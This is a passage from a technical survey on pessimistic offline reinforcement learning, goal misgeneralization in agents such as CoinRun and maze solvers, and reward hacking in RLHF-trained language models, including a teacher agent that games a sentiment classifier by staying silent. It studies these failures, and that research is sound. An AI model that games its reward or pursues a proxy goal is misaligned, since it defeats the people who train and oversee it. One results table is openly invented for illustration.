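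Theorem 2 gives the opposite case. For some tasks, there are mildly pessimistic values that produce perfect behavior in training but are guaranteed to fail in some new position, while far more pessimistic symmetric values succeed. The cause is that the network treats the pattern of the penalties as a feature of the task. Suppose the right action is always worth 1 and a wrong one 0.8, and that the data cover positions 0 and 1. An uneven penalty subtracts 0.6 from the wrong action at position 0 and 0.3 at position 1, perhaps because the dataset contains more records of it there. A network that extends the trend in a straight line gives these values:

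| | Position 0 (recorded) | Position 1 (recorded) | Position 2 (new) | Position 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong action, uneven penalty | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Wrong action, penalty of 10 everywhere | −9.2 | −9.2 | −9.2 | −9.2 |

At position 3 the mild penalty becomes a bonus, and the policy chooses the wrong action. The penalty of 10 does no harm, although it is more than sixteen times as large as the largest mild penalty.

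The arm experiment tested both theorems with networks of ordinary width. The table shows average returns over 50 training runs, where 1.0 is the best score any setting reached.

| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric values, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric values, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric values, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
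| Asymmetric values, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

More pessimism improved the results in new positions when the values were symmetric, probably because a larger penalty on wrong actions widens the margin. It made the results worse when the values were asymmetric, though the last of those results partly reflects poor training, since the network also failed in the positions it had trained on.

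In practice, offline learners don't receive symmetric values, because their pessimism depends on the dataset's coverage. To correct for this, Weltevrede and colleagues tested a *consistency loss*, which penalizes any difference between the policy network's outputs for a recorded observation and for a copy rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The usual alternative, data augmentation, adds the rotated copies to the training data. The researchers trained IQL on recordings from one shoulder position and tested it at positions all around the circle.

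| Dataset | No rotated copies | Rotated copies as extra data | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The consistency loss helped most where the data were poor, and the results for CQL were similar. The loss measures only whether the outputs agree, not whether they are accurate. The evidence comes from one small simulated task, and the designers have to know the symmetry in advance.

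That knowledge can also help rule out a wrong goal. In the corridor from the section on proofs, the coin is always at the right end. Suppose the designers add a loss that requires the policy to take the mirrored action in the mirror image of every recorded state. Mirroring puts the coin in cell 1 and leaves the program in cell 3, so the policy must now go left. A policy that heads for the right end regardless of the coin would violate this requirement. The designers have ruled out the proxy goal by adding the fact that left and right don't matter, which the recordings did not contain and no penalty on values would supply.

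### Guarantees across environments

In *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for pessimism in new environments, but it does not cover CQL, IQL or BCQ. They assume that the n training environments and the new ones are drawn at random from the same distribution, and that each transition is labeled with its environment. Each dataset must also meet the compliance condition of Jin and colleagues, so the recorded rewards must be the true ones for that environment.

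Their algorithm PERM evaluates a candidate policy in each environment separately, subtracting a penalty Γ for uncertainty as pessimistic value iteration does. It then picks the policy with the highest average of these cautious estimates. With probability 1 − δ, its average return in environments from the distribution falls short of that of the best single policy, π*, by at most

7 · √(2 · log(6N/δ)/n) + (2/n) · Σᵢ Σₕ E_π*[Γ(s, a)]

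N measures the number of meaningfully different policies. The square-root term comes from having seen only n environments, and it halves when n quadruples. The double sum runs over environments and time steps, and is small if the data from each environment cover the path that π* takes there. More recordings from the same environments shrink only the double sum, which is consistent with the finding that varied data help where more data alone do not.

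PERM has to keep a separate model for every environment. A model-free alternative, PPPO, updates one policy on each environment in turn and returns one of the resulting n policies at random. In its guarantee, the corresponding error term for having few environments is 10 · H · √(log|A|/n), where H is the number of steps, |A| is the number of actions, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Procgen has 15 actions, so this term alone exceeds the largest possible return H unless n is above 270. With the 200 levels of the offline benchmark, the guarantee would be vacuous, and reducing the term to a tenth of H would take about 27,000 levels.

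The environment labels matter because a learner without them effectively learns from a blend. In a simple case modeled on one in the paper, two environments look identical. Going up gives a reward of 1 in one and −1 in the other, going down gives the reverse, and going straight gives 0.5 in both. The people who recorded the data knew which environment they were in, so in the merged data up and down always have a reward of 1. A learner concludes that either is better than going straight, and gets 0 on average. Pessimism does not help, because the dataset covers up and down well.

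Wang and colleagues offer this as a reason why CQL might do worse than cloning in Procgen, but the example supports that only weakly. A cloned policy would go up half the time and down half the time, which also earns 0. In Procgen, the screen shows much of the level, so different levels rarely look identical.

The guarantee can also hold for an agent with a wrong goal, because it concerns only the *average* return over the distribution, and the wrong goal of the corner-seeking mouse from the first section barely lowers that average. If the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in a thousand, a sample of 200 mazes has about an 82% chance of containing no such maze. If someone then moves the cheese in most mazes, the new mazes come from a different distribution and the guarantee does not apply.

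### Two readings of a low score

A low score on a new level doesn't show whether the agent has lost its ability or is using it for something else. In Heist, PPO solved about 69% of the training levels but solved new levels only as often as random play did. It may be unable to navigate an unfamiliar layout, or it may be skillfully repeating a routine that earned rewards in the old layouts. In WebShop, a policy that buys a partly matching product may have failed to find the right one, or it may have learned to buy something of roughly the right kind.

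We also can't tell from a score below random play whether an agent is incompetent or is competently pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that pushes against a wall forever can do worse than chance, but so can a competent one, like the agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment that skillfully followed the wrong partner.

High scores are ambiguous too. In CoinRun's new levels the coin is still at the end, so running to the end scores as well as going for the coin. Each WebShop request states the new goal, as the targets do in the goal-conditioned version of OGBench, so the test mainly measures how well a policy follows requests. To distinguish lost ability from a wrong goal, a test needs levels where the candidate goals lead to different actions, and a record of where the agent went as well as its score.

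## Experiments on agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) modified several Procgen games to distinguish agents that learned a wrong goal from agents that lost an ability. They trained their agents online with PPO and used no offline pessimism. Most other experiments on wrong goals didn't use it either.

### The coin that moved

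In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin at random reachable places in new levels. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

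The team counted two outcomes separately. In a *capability failure*, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In *goal misgeneralization*, it reaches the end of the level without getting the coin. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the team also calculated how often a policy that ignores the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed the coin less often than that policy would, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

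In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only moves right, sometimes jumping. The difference of 3.63 points may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

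Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents run past it much less often, and that larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another online algorithm and ten training runs per setting. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which confirms that they collected most of the coins by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

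A little variety in the training data does not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, although by then many training mazes had the cheese outside the corner.

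Short training episodes can also hide the difference between two goals. In a grid world by Shah and colleagues, the agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters attack it. It can also pick up shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters nearby. When they ran for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. A dataset of short recordings could produce the same wrong goal even if every reward label were correct.

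### What the values and the policy had learned

PPO trains an actor and a critic. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's values for 950 CoinRun images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had moved toward the highest values, it would have stopped at the wall. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which showed that it had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

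This matters for pessimistic methods because they differ in how they turn values into actions. In games with a short list of actions, conservative Q-learning (CQL) picks the action with the highest value, so a proxy in the value function determines the behavior. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a separate policy, which could learn a different proxy from the value networks. In either case, the recordings cover the end of the level well, so a penalty on rare actions doesn't lower the value of going there.

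Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path is under a goal-seeking policy, averaged over a list of possible goals, with how probable it is under a simple set of fixed reactions. On a small grid, the test gave a path to the goal's old position a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and a mostly random path about 7%. The calculation is impractical in complex environments, where nobody can list all the plausible goals.

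### A worst case over environments

Training for the best average return may produce a mouse that always heads for the corner of the maze if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case *regret* instead, which is the largest shortfall from the best possible return in any maze. With returns between 0 and 1, that mouse's regret can be as high as 1 in a maze where the cheese has moved, however rare such mazes are, so minimizing worst-case regret rules out its behavior.

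The theorem holds because the policy can see which maze it is in. Some policy therefore acts optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.001 of that, the regret is at most 0.001 in every maze, and so also in any mixture of them that the agent meets later. The theorem assumes that training can use the mazes with moved cheese and that the rewards there are correct. If the policy can't see the whole maze, the bound must also include the regret that no policy could avoid.

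Maximizing the worst-case *return* would not work as well as minimizing the worst-case regret. If the cheese is walled off in one maze, every policy gets 0 there, so a mouse that looks for cheese and one that runs to the corner have the same worst-case return. Both have zero regret in that maze, so their worst-case regret can still differ because of other mazes. Pessimistic value learning uses low estimates of return, and it had the same problem in the corridor example when the worst case included a value function that gave 0 to every policy.

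An adversary searched for levels with high regret and trained the agent on them more often. One version could only replay levels it had already drawn at random, and a more flexible one also edited them. The team compared both with ordinary training on random levels, using PPO throughout. The share of levels that distinguish the two goals ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with further runs at 0% and 100%.

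| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the world with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels separated the goals. When the flexible adversary was given the best possible return in each level, it remained robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of these levels. Otherwise, it had to estimate the best return from the agent's past results, and it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests world. The separating levels there contain few chests, so the agent rarely earns a high return by chance, and the estimated regret is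 too low. When no training level separated the goals, the adversary could help only if its edits could create such a level.

The adversary gives rare levels more weight, whereas CQL, which penalizes rare actions, averages its loss over the dataset. A maze that makes up a thousandth of the records therefore has about a thousandth of the influence. The common log-sum-exp version of CQL's penalty equals the behavior cloning loss when the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(Q). So in a maze where the cheese has been moved, the penalty pulls the policy towards the cheese if the recorded mouse went there, and towards the corner if it did not.

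The penalty can even strengthen a proxy that the network has started to learn. Suppose the network responds to the mouse's position but not to the cheese, and turning away from the corner makes up 1% of the records at some position. With two actions, a uniform μ and α = 0.1, the tabular formula lowers the value of turning away by 0.1 × (0.5/0.01 − 1) = 4.9, which is more than the largest possible return in the maze, 1.

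### Conservative Q-learning with a moved goal

An offline learner can't create new mazes, but it can train more often on the unusual ones in its dataset. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues tested this with CQL in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023). Their study is also the closest existing test of a pessimistic learner on a moved goal. The dataset held 6,000 episodes from Procgen's Maze with the goal in the top right corner and 200, about 3%, with the goal at a random place.

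Some agents trained on records drawn uniformly from the dataset. Others trained more often on records where several Q-networks disagreed about the advantage of an action, or where the Bellman error was large. All the agents did about equally well when the goal was in the usual corner. With random goals, the agents that sampled uniformly needed about twice as many training steps to reach their best performance, although the final rewards were similar.

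The uniformly trained agents with lower rewards still found their way to the top right corner of difficult mazes. They could still navigate but went to the wrong place, so CQL's penalty did not prevent them from learning the wrong goal. Tests on ordinary mazes would not have shown this. Performance there stopped improving after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps, so designers who stopped training then could have deployed an agent that ignored the goal's position.

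Gupta and colleagues found a similar delay in a small traffic simulation. They added a tile that flashed yellow whenever the vehicle ahead was blocked, and following the tile instead of the traffic light was correct for 98% of the data. CQL needed four times as many training steps as on the same data without the tile. Sampling the data according to how much the Q-networks disagreed removed most of the delay. However, when the team displayed the agent's previous action on the screen in 20 Atari games, this cue misled the agents in only a few.

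These experiments show that a pessimistic learner can acquire a wrong goal and can unlearn it if the data contain enough counterexamples. They all use CQL and vary how the data are sampled, so they can't show whether its penalty made the wrong goal more or less likely. The evidence that low-scoring agents went to the old corner comes from watching them rather than counting how often they did so.

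*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares CQL with other learners on new goals. The policy receives the goal as an input and has to move a point on a plane to given coordinates. The recorded goals lay mostly on the upper half of a circle, and the tests used the whole circle and a larger one. After training on clean expert data, CQL's paths stayed in the upper half even when the goal was below. Behavior cloning reached the new goals from the same data but failed when the data were noisy. A weighted imitation method, similar to the way IQL extracts its policy, did well on every dataset.

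Removing the pessimism did not help, because an ordinary actor-critic learner overestimated the value of actions missing from the data and took odd paths. CQL's failure is hard to classify, because its policy may have learned to go up or may have been unable to move through the unfamiliar lower half.

### Confusion in a learned reward

A reward model can also give an agent the wrong goal, even when people's preferences are correct. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti designed six grid-world tasks to study this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell, and the water ripples while the agent moves. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop, still water predicts success. A reward model may then learn to reward still water, which an agent can produce by stopping anywhere. In the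 other three, the goal has its usual position or color 90% of the time in training, but other positions or colors are more common in testing.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward models offline on 300 or 600 comparisons between recorded episodes, then trained the policies online with PPO on the learned reward. Their own method, IMPEC, has the same number of comparisons but uses some of them to sort episodes into a ranked list. It picks the episode whose rank should reveal the most about the reward model, and each placement implies a preference between that episode and the others on the list. The table gives average true returns over five runs, with the p-value for IMPEC's advantage.

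| Task | Misleading feature | Random comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Still water | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Still water | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, varying goal | Goal position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Key color | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Door position | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

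The advantage is clear in only one task, and every method did poorly at going to a door. In a separate experiment with 25 runs per method, 6 runs failed with random comparisons and 2 with IMPEC, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Without the ranking, failures rose back to 6. More data also helped, but random comparisons needed ten times as many preference pairs to give equally consistent results.

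Both remedies give the reward model better evidence about what people want. A later offline stage that uses pessimism would leave the reward model unchanged and would train on its wrong labels for the recordings with an unusual goal.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to train CQL or IQL on recordings with a fixed goal, move the goal, and measure how the result changes with the strength of pessimism. CoinRun would be a suitable test because researchers already know how online agents behave in it.

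The recordings should come from an agent that goes for the coin wherever it is. Separate datasets of equal size would have the coin at a random place in 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 100% of the levels. A second set of recordings, from an agent that always runs to the end, would show how much the result depends on the recorded behavior. Both sets need many different levels, because offline agents have done poorly on new Procgen levels, and it's hard to tell which goal an agent has learned if it can't finish a level.

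The experiment would compare ordinary Q-learning, CQL with α between 0.1 and 4, IQL with τ between 0.5 and 0.9, and behavior cloning, using the same network and about ten training runs for each. Kostrikov and colleagues designed IQL to exclude unrecorded actions at every τ, so changing τ affects only how optimistically it values recorded ones. The researchers should tune every method on ordinary levels only, because designers unaware of the proxy would do the same.

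In the test levels, the coin should be off the direct route to the end, so that agents rarely hit it by accident. In each run, the agent then either reaches the coin, reaches the end of the level without it, or reaches neither, which is a capability failure. The counts need careful interpretation, because pessimism may make agents more capable without changing their goal. The table gives invented results for 100 test levels.

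| Case | Died or got stuck | Ran past the coin | Took the coin | Share of competent runs that passed the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Pessimism improves only ability | 10 | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| Pessimism also corrects the goal | 10 | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Pessimism strengthens the proxy | 10 | 81 | 9 | 90% |

If pessimism improves only ability, the number of agents that run past the coin more than doubles, even though their goal is the same. The last column corrects for this by leaving out failed runs. If pessimism guards only against errors about unrecorded actions, the share in that column should stay about the same as the penalty grows. If it also guards against a wrong goal, the share should fall, whichever agent made the recordings.

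The dataset with no moved coins is the hardest test, because "get the coin" and "reach the end" give identical rewards in it. If the share fell consistently there, it would mean that the penalty changes how the network generalizes, since the penalty can't add information about the goal. With a few moved coins, the recorded behavior will probably matter, because CQL resembles cloning. The penalty should help if the recorded agent went for the coin in those levels, and do harm if it ran past.

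## When a pessimistic policy goes on training, including in language models

Recorded data limit how good a policy can become, so designers often follow offline training with *online fine-tuning*, in which the policy acts and learns from the results. It can then try actions that pessimism kept it from taking. This lets it correct value estimates that were too low, but it can also find new ways to collect a wrong reward.

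The Hopper agents trained with negated rewards stayed upright only because falling would have taken them outside the data. If such an agent kept learning online, it would sooner or later fall and find that a fall ends the stream of negative rewards, and it would then probably learn to fall. A positive data bias therefore protects a learner only while the learner avoids what the data don't cover.

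### Why a conservative Q-function loses ground

Even with correct rewards, a policy can get worse when fine-tuning begins. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, pretrained a policy for a simulated robot arm with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and then let it train online. Its success rate dropped at once and recovered only after a large amount of new experience. The recovery coincided with a jump in the learned values, which had been far below the true returns.

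Suppose that in some state the pretrained policy takes an action worth 0.9, which CQL values at only 0.3. A second action is worth 0.5. If the program tries the second action before correcting its estimate for the first, the second looks better, so the policy switches to it and loses 0.4 in value.

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) limits how low the values can go. It requires the policy's learned value in each recorded state to be at least V_β(s), the value of the behavior policy there, which Nakamoto and colleagues estimate from the recorded returns. If V_β is 0.6 in the example, the second action no longer looks better. The method changes one term of CQL's penalty:

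α · (E_μ[max(Q(s, a), V_β(s))] − E_β[Q(s, a)])

Once the value of an action falls below V_β, the maximum is a constant and the downward push stops.

The table gives averages over 11 tasks, with 100 the best possible score. Regret is the average shortfall during fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. SAC is an ordinary online algorithm with no pessimism.

| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after | Regret |
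|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC from scratch | – | 4 | 0.96 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL helped most when the dataset was narrow. On varied data, CQL's values were already high enough, and the two methods did about equally well. This is awkward for designers who doubt their reward labels, because narrow data of acceptable behavior gave the best protection against false labels.

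Calibration can't correct a wrong reward, because V_β comes from the same reward labels as everything else. Nakamoto and colleagues also note that they did not consider fine-tuning on a different task from the pretraining one, as would happen if someone changed the goal.

### After the recordings are gone

Cal-QL keeps training on the old data alongside the new. When Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed the old data in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, CQL and IQL fell to almost no success on a simulated kitchen task and never recovered. Cal-QL dipped and recovered, but hardly improved on its starting point. They attribute the drop in the conservative methods to a downward spiral. The first online steps lead to unfamiliar states and actions, whose values pessimism has made very low. Backups then spread these low values to the states the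 policy visits, and CQL's penalty keeps lowering the values of actions that the few new records don't contain.

Their remedy is to collect 5,000 steps with the pretrained policy held fixed, then run an ordinary online algorithm without pessimism. Soon after fine-tuning starts, therefore, the only pessimism left is whatever the initial networks retain.

A behavior constraint can also stop working without the recorded data. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that, like batch-constrained Q-learning, use a generative model of the recorded behavior. If that model keeps learning by imitation online, it imitates the agent's own recent actions and soon forgets the recorded ones. Making the imitation term ten times stronger or weaker did not prevent the collapse, but freezing the model while the value function kept learning did. On one task with two cubes,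 success after a million online steps was 0.85 with the model frozen immediately and 0.40 with continued imitation. Freezing did not prevent the collapse for policies that represent actions with a single bell curve.

This suggests that, when the goal is wrong, the behavior a constraint refers to matters more than the constraint's strength. If an agent has learned a proxy goal online and is constrained to stay close to its own recent behavior, the constraint would keep it pursuing the proxy. A frozen model avoids this, but it can only propose actions like those in the old recordings. If those actions always led to the right end of the corridor, the value function might learn that the coin has moved, but few of the proposed actions would lead to it.

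Researchers still disagree about what to carry over from offline training. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose staying close to the pretrained policy if it earns more than the average recorded episode, and to the dataset if it earns less. This rule predicted correctly in 45 of 63 settings and predicted the opposite of the actual result in 3. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, compared pretrained and random Q-functions on six robot-arm tasks, starting from the same imitation-trained policy. Pretraining the Q-function helped little and did harm on several tasks. They attribute this to the pretrained Q-function estimating the value of the old policy, while fine-tuning needs the value of a better one. They pretrained with ordinary backups, so the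 result doesn't directly test CQL, but designers who discarded the pretrained Q-function would also discard any pessimism stored in it. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) still lists an initial loss of performance as a risk for Cal-QL.

### Preference optimization as a behavior constraint

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference-based learning, the language model trains on the scores of a learned reward model. A penalty, β times the KL divergence, keeps it near a *reference model*, usually the model before this training. For a prompt x and response y, the best policy under this objective, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, is

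π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(y|x)/β)

This is the tabular solution for behavior regularization, with the reference model in place of the behavior policy and β in place of α.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method by Rafailov and others, turns the formula around. If the policy determines the reward up to a constant, there is no need for a separate reward model. DPO puts the implied rewards into the usual formula for preferences and trains the policy on recorded comparisons with the loss

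−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))])

Here y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ are 4^(1/β) times the reference model's. That factor is about 1.6 for β = 3, 4 for β = 1, and about a million for β = 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

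DPO resembles the methods in this report because it learns from fixed data and stays near a reference. Its β, like their penalties, does not depend on whether the recorded preferences are right. But DPO learns no value function and uses no backup, so an overestimate in one state cannot spread to earlier ones. For the same reason, it cannot pass back the low value of missing data, the mechanism that kept the pessimistic agents in the lava grid alive.

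### Does more conservative training lead to more reward hacking?

*Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that a model that started online training closer to its reference exploited a flawed reward more, the opposite of what one might expect. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference. They then continued training online against the average score of three smaller reward models. Those models had learned from general preference data, while the online prompts were school mathematics problems from GSM8K, where the researchers could check the answers. The reported damage from reward hacking was 31.1 for β = 0.310, 43.0 for β = 1.000 and 145.8 for β = 2.379.

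Sahoo and colleagues call this a perfect and statistically significant rank correlation. But three numbers can be ordered in six ways, so chance alone would produce this order one time in six. They report no repeated runs, and they tested one language model on one task. The online penalty also gets stronger as β rises, so the three runs differ in both stages.

The measure of damage is another problem. It divides the current reward score and accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up the differences over time, counting negative ones as zero. Most of the differences were negative, and in the run with the lowest β they fell to about −3 million. A number that large could arise if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide by roughly 0.0000001. Any later correct answer would push the difference far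 below zero, so it would add nothing to the total. This may explain the least conservative run's low damage score.

Their explanation has gaps too. They argue that a large β makes responses less varied, which leaves the reward models unsure and easy to exploit. But the measured variety (entropy) was almost the same in all three models, between 0.81 and 0.82. Entropy also rises with β in their appendix proof but falls in the proposition that the proof is meant to support. The disagreement between reward models did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09. It is reasonable to think that staying close to a reference gives no protection against a different reward model used later, but this experiment is weak evidence that conservative training makes matters worse.

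### When the reference only imitates

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger argument, which starts from the fact that the reference model usually only imitates people the designers trust. Suppose those people would never take some action, but the imitator, having seen limited data, gives it a small probability. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

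The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful imitator can't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable account of the people's behavior and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any account, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event, and afterwards predicts whatever actions get the most reward. Both fit the past data equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's weight, about one part in a million. If a policy starts maximizing reward after the event, its total KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most about 14 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), however long it continues. More training data hardly help, because simple unprecedented events keep happening.

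They tested part of this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral's own predictions was limited to 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, a safe 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. Longer conversations with the same limit had empty replies at least as often. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

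A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that as many as one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent throughout, but nobody has counted. They also concede that their ideal imitator is unrealistic and that the experiment does not show that reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general. Still, the experiment supports the most important step here, that an agent can turn a small permitted departure into a lasting change of behavior.

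Batch-constrained Q-learning and the behavior-regularized methods that clone the behavior policy share this weakness, because they too measure distance from an imitation of that policy. Some of the difficulty is specific to KL. Under the χ² divergence, which appears in CQL's main theorem, the same one-in-a-million switch would incur a penalty of about a million instead of 14, but such a strict measure would also rule out good but rare responses. Another remedy is to make the reward model pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* (2025) notes that KL penalties leave room for reward hacking, and reports that training on a pessimistic reward prevents it without such a penalty.

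Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the trusted people's behavior that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people's behavior.

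This is the only form of pessimism here that responds to an ambiguous goal. In the recorded corridor, "they go to the coin" and "they go to the right end" predict the same moves. When the coin is in cell 1, the first account gives going left a probability of 1 and the second gives it 0, and the reverse holds for going right. The lowest probability is 0 for both moves, so the program asks. But the ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a group of neural networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. If every network in the group had learned to go right, they would all agree, and the program would walk away from the coin without asking.
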